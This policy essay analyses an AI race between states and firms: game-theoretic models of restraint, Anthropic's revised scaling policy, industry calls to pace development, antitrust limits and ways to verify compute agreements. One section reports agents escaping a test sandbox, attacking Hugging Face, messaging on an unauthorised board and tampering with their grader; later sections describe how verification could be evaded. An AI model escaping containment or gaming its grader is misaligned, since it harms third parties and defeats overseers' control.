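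Some planners don't consider restraint at all. In a 1903 memorandum, a British army planner assessed whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and favoured building. He left out the possibility that neither would build. An official who agrees with Trump that "whoever wins SI wins" could easily make the same omission.

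### Keeping a promise over time

A prisoner's dilemma need not end badly if the players expect to meet again, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Suppose that both states restrain themselves until one of them discovers cheating, after which both race for good, and that cheating goes unseen for k rounds. Restraint holds only when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T is the temptation, the payoff from racing alone. R is the reward for joint restraint, and P is the punishment, the payoff when both race. δ measures patience on a scale from 0 to 1. A state with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A state that cheats gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, while a state that complies gets R throughout. The inequality holds when complying is worth at least as much as cheating.

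At r = 1%, the right-hand side is 3.9/4.95, or about 0.79. If a state discovers cheating after one round, a δ of 0.79 is enough. If it takes two rounds, δ must be at least 0.89, and if it takes five, at least 0.95. Longer delays require more patience from both governments because the cheat profits for longer before the penalty arrives. Inspections and satellites help here mainly by reducing k. At r = 5%, T is smaller than R, so nobody gains by cheating a partner who restrains itself, and patience does not matter.

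All this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Suppose the cheat uses the hidden rounds to build a system that can disable its rival's data centres and weapons. The rival can then never punish it, so the cheat goes on collecting T, and no value of δ is high enough to sustain restraint. At r = 1%, restraint fails, however patient the states are, once unseen cheating has more than about a 21% chance of producing such a lead.

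Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again, however often, does not help, because the one who is cheated may be dead. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Two sides cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because at least one would have an incentive to break it. Better communication would not help the gunslingers, because they already understand each other.

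He also showed that peace cannot be sustained if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the war's combined cost to both sides, measured as a share of what is at stake. If a state would win 70% of the time by striking first and 30% by striking second, the advantage of striking first is 40 percentage points. If war would cost each side 15% of the stakes, the combined cost is only 30%, so no peaceful settlement is stable. Fearon doubted that leaders often face such an extreme case, and he noted that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. He thought first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

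*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the more specific concern that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. But some strategists hope that threats to sabotage a rival's projects could enforce restraint.

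But as Katzke and Futerman point out, a decisive lead would require a sudden leap in military power, large enough to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. If cheating yields a smaller lead, the cheated state can still respond.

Jervis advised breaking one large exchange into many small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more, and neither gains much from a single betrayal. For example, rivals could start by exchanging warnings about AI incidents and agree on limits on the training of new systems later.

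### Which agreement?

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for restraint in continuous time, but thought his colleagues worried too much about cheating and not enough about bargaining. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one. Washington might propose to freeze each country's computing power at its present level, which would preserve the American advantage. Beijing might propose equal ceilings. Even if both governments preferred either deal to a race, each would have a reason to hold out for its own.

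Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A government that cares about the distant future has more to gain from good terms, because they will last, and loses less by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient outcome, the two sides take a year on average to agree. If they discounted the future by only 5%, his formula would give an average of two years. Delay mostly costs money in a trade dispute, but two states that race while they negotiate risk disaster the whole time.

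This result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible, with no compromise between them. Fearon admits that the theory gives no clear answer when the parties can compromise. However, governments often behave as if they can't compromise, because a new offer can mean another political fight at home.

He also predicted that if states don't believe they could enforce a deal, they may not bargain at all, may discuss how to make monitoring possible, or may sign "vague agreements for various political purposes". The unwritten Shenzhen understanding fits the last description well, but it could also have come from a hurried conversation between two leaders who had other things to discuss.

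States tend to negotiate seriously only where they think they can enforce the result. A good record of compliance with past treaties may therefore show that governments chose subjects where agreements were easy to enforce. AI may not be such a subject, so past treaties may offer less encouragement than they seem to.

### Knowing more about the rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that sharing information, which most agreements involve, can do harm. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of care, and the highest score wins. The more careful the winner, the more likely its AI is to work safely instead of causing a disaster.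 "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees its rival close behind will cut corners to stay in front, although it could be careful if it had a comfortable margin.

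The paper's results are more mixed than its summary, which says that the danger grows as the teams know more. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. With both enmity and the importance of capability set at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

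This is only a partial argument against inspections, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop and can only choose how recklessly to race. Inspectors can remove a reason to race by confirming that a rival is not training a forbidden system, but they may add one if they also reveal that the rival is three weeks behind. Under a sensible agreement, inspectors would therefore tell each side whether the other is complying and as little as possible about how good its technology is. Each side would still know something about the other's technology, since AI companies publish test scores to advertise their models.

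### Why should the leader sign?

The states in the invented example are equals, but the United States is ahead of China, and a leader may think it has less to gain from a deal. If the leader would win a race 80% of the time and r = 1%, it can expect 6.92 from racing, so it would turn down an equal deal worth 5. The weaker state can expect only 0.98 from the race and should accept almost any deal worth more.

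A deal is still possible, but only an unequal one. A split of about 7.3 to 2.7 would be as easy to enforce as an equal split between equals. But Chinese leaders would have to sign a treaty that confirmed their country's inferiority, just when some of them may expect it to catch up. In Fearon's model, the side that loses least without an agreement holds out longest, so the leading country would have little reason to soften its terms.

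The objection is much weaker if the danger is greater. At r = 5%, the same leader can expect only 2.6 from the race. Even a leader certain of winning would get 4.5, less than it would get from an equal deal. An American government that believed the higher estimate would have good reason to sign, despite its lead.

### What if there is no finishing line?

AI could spread gradually through economies and armies, as industrial machinery did. A state that fell behind could then recover, and the race might have no single winner. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could keep rough military parity in that case, but they deliberately assume otherwise in their argument about superintelligence.

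Suppose the state that held back can partly catch up, so that it still gets 3 of the prize and the lone racer gets 7. At r = 1% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but if each state discovers cheating after one round, the patience needed for restraint falls from 0.79 to 0.47. The game now becomes an assurance problem at about r = 1.9% instead of 4.5%. The ability to catch up also makes trust much safer. At r = 5%, a state needs only 36% confidence that its rival will hold back, rather than 90%.

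Americans had a version of this argument over the hydrogen bomb, when they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on the hydrogen bomb. Supporters thought that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got it first.

A state that is able to catch up quickly could also break out of an agreement quickly, so each side would want this ability for itself and worry about it in the other. A slower contest might also make loss of control less likely, which would lower r and bring back some of the temptation to race. In any case, leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, and leaders will race if they are convinced that there is a finishing line.

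### More than two players

Trust becomes harder to sustain as the number of players grows. Suppose that a single racer would spoil an agreement, and that each state is 95% confident that each of the others will show restraint. With two states, this confidence exceeds the 90% that restraint requires at r = 5%. With five, the chance that all four of the others show restraint falls to 81%, so each state would race. More teams usually increase the risk of disaster in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues as well. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and no information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises that risk from zero to 60%.

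Very few states currently have the chips, data centres and expertise to compete at the frontier. If the United States and China agreed on restraint, they could probably make it hard for anyone else to take their place, though this would become more difficult as the technology got cheaper.

Treating each country as a single player is a simplification, because the companies that would have to hold back compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals.

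## Why do competing AI firms not hold back on their own?

Suppose a company with a quarter of the market for advanced AI stops training new models for six months because it fears losing control of them. Its customers can switch to a rival within days, some of its best researchers may follow them, and its investors will question the decision. The company bears nearly all of the losses from the pause, but it removes at most its own share of the danger, and less if its rivals spend their new revenue on training faster.

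Competing firms are therefore in much the same position as the two states in the invented race. But unlike governments, which can sign a treaty to slow down, companies that agree to do so may be breaking the law.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to promise restraint anyway in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the rules required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't manage that in time, it would pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

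Anthropic's promise was never quite unconditional. In the first version, the company reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". In the second, it extended this right to cases where a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed that Anthropic had bound itself.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay in only two situations. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if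 Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Neither promise would require Anthropic to hold back in a close race against a careless rival, because it would have no lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Yet in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company has the most reason to cut corners in this situation.

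Pausing can also end a company's obligation under the first promise. A company with a four-month lead that pauses for four months no longer has a lead, and may then resume whether or not its model is safe.

The second promise works only if someone else acts first. If every company promised to be careful provided that all the others were, they would all be keeping their word whether they were all careful or all careless. Such pledges can still help in an assurance problem, because a firm that sees its rivals holding back has already said that it will match them. But the firm needs good evidence of what its rivals are doing, which the pledges don't provide.

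### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness instead. Third, some safeguards were beyond any single firm's ability. RAND, an American research organisation, judged it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable states.

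Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is reasonable, but any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make it, and most of them probably do. If they all act on it, none of them will pause.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but continues anyway would not have the same effect. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for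 regulation.

Even so, they came to accept the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it might have required a pause. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one it would not keep. They are probably right, although a company that breaks a strong promise at least has to do so in public.

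Anthropic later softened the change a little. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company has committed only to consider pausing.

### OpenAI stops after an accident

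In the summer of 2026, one company did hold back on its own. That July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through ExploitGym, a set of security tests, when they escaped the sealed-off environment meant to contain them. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face's systems. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

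OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. On 18 August it announced that it had halted, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

So competition does not always prevent a firm from pausing alone. But OpenAI had strong private reasons to stop. Its agents had just attacked another company, and it could not be sure that the next test would end differently, so continuing would also have put OpenAI at risk. A company has much less reason to stop if the harm would fall mainly on outsiders or is several years away. It also loses far fewer customers by stopping for two weeks than for a year.

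What a company holds back also matters. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that firms could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, because about 95% of the escaped agents ran on an internal research model.

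### Asking for a common brake

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two of his co-founders (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

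The number of signatures soon passed 1,200. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a shared view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk one alone. The signatories wanted someone to develop a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. They left open when to use it, which may be why so many people from rival firms could sign.

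On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had been dangerous in every respect except ability. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Less severe incidents had also happened at Anthropic.

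He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system behaves. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he believed even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
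2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, giving evaluators access inside the company, without waiting for other firms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same access. These pledges are useful because evaluators inside each company could supply the evidence that conditional promises depend on.

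In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down while it is ahead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

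The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint about countries, saying that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei's third step includes China, and he did not insist on taking the steps in order, but in his second step companies in democratic countries would set common standards among themselves. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

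Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He now also wanted legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

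### The White House Accord

The American government chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

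The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and a committee of independent directors receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each can choose an auditor it likes. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

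Most of this had not yet happened in early December. On 3 December, officials met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by then.

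### May competitors agree to slow down?

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a prosecutor or plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

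Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI companies would therefore have to argue that their agreement made the product better, even though their main reason for wanting an agreement is that the race is harmful.

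A company may still slow down by itself, because the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued the four firms on 18 September. The subscribers accept that each firm may choose to hold back for safety, but say that the firms conspired to do so and made paid subscriptions less valuable as a result. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite the July statement.

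The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives who praise an essay have not settled who will slow down, by how much or for how long, and American courts generally require more than evidence that rivals acted alike. But the more precise and dependable the companies make their plan, the more it will look like the agreement the plaintiffs describe. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reported that American competition lawyers had the same worry about a collective slowdown.

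Existing antitrust exceptions help only a little. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and members who notify the authorities risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. Rivals could use the act to study safety together, but it does not generally cover agreements that restrict members' separate research, as a slowdown would. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

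Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. AI companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading firms from challengers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had sounded more flexible in the spring. He said he was open to "creative solutions", though he also promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

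Companies can coordinate more safely by lobbying together for a law. American courts have long allowed competitors to do this, even when the law would restrict competition. If Congress then set limits for everyone, companies could obey them without conspiring with each other.

### From a treaty to a company

A treaty would depend on national laws that bind AI companies. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train an AI system above a certain size without a licence. OpenAI and Alibaba would not be parties to the agreement, so each government would need its own licensing law, with penalties large enough to deter a very rich company. Governments similarly use national laws to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to chemical companies.

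The planned US–China incident channel also depends on compulsory reporting, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about accidents. A report could embarrass them, invite lawsuits and show rivals what their models can do. The four layers of the White House Accord don't solve this, because findings go to the company's board, not the government.

Some US states have compulsory rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic notes, and California also requires quarterly risk reports. But the federal government, not the states, makes treaties. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary federal scheme for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That month, Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block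 dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

The US government can already stop a product at short notice. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, as Fortune reported. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor tool for supervising an experiment inside an American laboratory.

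It is hard to decide whether the law or the treaty should come first. A government that passes strict limits before it has a treaty puts its whole industry at the same disadvantage as a company that pauses alone. If it signs the treaty first, its legislature may refuse to pass the law. To solve this, two countries could each pass a law that takes effect only when the other has a matching one in force. This would protect both from holding back alone, but each would still need to know whether the other was enforcing its law.

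## Can one state check that another keeps its promise?

To check that a rival is enforcing a law on AI, a government could ask to send inspectors into the rival's data centres. The inspectors might confirm that every training run was legal, but they might also learn how the rival's best models work, how many chips its army uses and which cable to cut in a war. Greater access would make their report more convincing, but it would also give the host more reason to keep them out.

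Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

### Enough to convince, too little to harm

In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

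The faster a secret weapons programme can succeed, the closer the inspection has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compared with keeping the agreement, a state would be 40 points better off if it secretly built a weapon, 20 points worse off if it were caught, and 1 point worse off for each round of secret work. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, inspectors have to catch at least 17% of failed attempts to deter it. If the chance is 30%, they have to catch at least 79%. A state that can safely allow only inspections that catch at most half of failed attempts could sign an agreement in the first case but not in the second.

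If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, even over a weapon that could decide a war. The other state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

States can check some limits without inspectors. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. Britain did not want anyone to see how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth.

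Iraq is a more recent case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, so American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Iraq was protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, rather than weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not posed this threat. That seems too confident, since the United States was already helping Saddam's opponents and wanted more than disarmament.

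They found the same worry on both sides throughout the Cold War. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is clearly common, but it is harder to say how often it was decisive. Their model assumes the two sides can agree on how to share the gains from a deal, though Fearon thought reaching that agreement was often the harder part.

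### Where does AI fall?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies. If outsiders can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will also see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but it stands apart from most of the economy and the army, so many states have let inspectors in. Drones and cyber weapons have both problems, and states have hardly managed to limit them.

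Space technology developed both problems over time. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, partly because early military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and businesses as well as armies were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. The Reagan administration also thought inspections would reveal too much.

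AI as a whole seems to belong in this group. Software that recognises tanks may look much like software that recognises ripe tomatoes, and one data centre can serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

But an agreement need not cover all of AI or single out its military uses. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to armies and hospitals alike, so inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have cost the economy far too much. A cap on only the largest training runs would cost less, but it would not solve the second problem, because inspectors would still have to enter buildings full of secrets.

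### Finding the chips

Chips, data centres and power lines are the easiest parts of AI to check, because they are physical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check on each other if either was willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They suggested that the two countries mainly track chips and rely less on searching for secret data centres. Satellites can spot a large building site but probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

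Each country would register its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips afterwards. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from production. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do most of this within a year or two if they were determined to. The millions of chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them.

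*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports this judgement. It rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspection takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The strictest form of audit, which would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on exported chips. For example, an auditor could direct a video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer says they are. This would test the methods before a treaty depended on them, but it would not show whether states would agree to such a treaty. An exporter can insist on checks as a condition of sale, whereas a treaty would also open American data centres to Chinese inspection.

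Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away. The weak point is the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

### A month or five years

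The number of chips determines how long a forbidden training run would take. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them would then need

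10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Sixteen of them would need about five years.

A cap on operations is not enough by itself, because a state with 1,000 hidden chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025, could break it between two monthly inspections. The proposal therefore also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that drafters can set a threshold in either total operations or operations per second. An agreement of this kind needs both, to limit how much computing a state does and how much it could do.

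The register has to be almost complete. If inspectors found 99% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could finish the run in three days. A cheating state might also link 63 groups of 16 chips, each group small enough to escape monitoring, for a total of just over 1,000. Slow connections between the groups would waste some of their computing power, but this loss is shrinking as distributed training methods improve.

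Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when the agreement begins would soon take far fewer:

| Years after the start | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
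|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 hours | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |

The parties could lower the limits every year, but not for long. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to five after one year, and after three years a single chip would be too many. At that point inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which would probably be impossible and which few people would want.

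Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. But a cap might slow the trend if researchers need large training runs to discover better algorithms. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on that, so they would also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips.

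### What are the chips doing?

Even a perfect register of chips would not show what each chip is computing. Training a new model and running an existing one (inference) both consist of simple arithmetic, and inspectors would have to tell them apart without stealing or leaking the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer should help show that a state is telling the truth about the computing it declares and is not hiding other computing. Three of the layers depend on equipment.

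The first is inside the chip, which would keep traces of its own activity for confidential analysis. This would give the most detailed picture, but only if both governments trusted the chip. After the dispute over Claude, Chinese officials would hardly trust a monitoring circuit designed in California. Scher and Thiergart thought secure new chips might take three to five years. Sealing an existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors it would be quicker, taking perhaps two years plus production time. Some versions could also stop the chip from working without a licence. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

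Network taps, the second layer, would copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the operator says it is running. They would miss work that stays inside a single chip, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a simpler point, the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would record what went in and out, but somebody would still have to check that the declared work accounts for that traffic.

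The third layer is sensors outside the chip that measure things like power use. Power use alone is a poor guide, because a cheat could make training look like inference by running it somewhat less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first watch the chips do approved work, with temporary access to the code, and record the pattern. The inspectors would then need to return only if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready within two years. Researchers are now testing the idea on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, with periods of training hidden inside what the operator had declared as inference.

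Sensors work best together with sample checks. The operator keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the record were false, and each false part failed when repeated, 60 random checks would expose the fraud 95% of the time. But these checks cover only the work that the operator has declared. To rule out other work, inspectors have to show that the declared work used nearly all of the chips' time, and the margin of error is worryingly wide. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator that falsely claimed to have repeated calculations in this way could hide five training runs at the proposed cap.

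Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder method that would need no access to code and could be ready within a year. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The right group size depends on the cap. At the rate assumed above, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months.

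An agreement might also require tests of finished models, for example to show that people can shut them down. Inspectors would then have to know that the model they tested was the one in use. A protected area on a chip could confirm this without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. The tests are also immature, as Anthropic found with its own tests.

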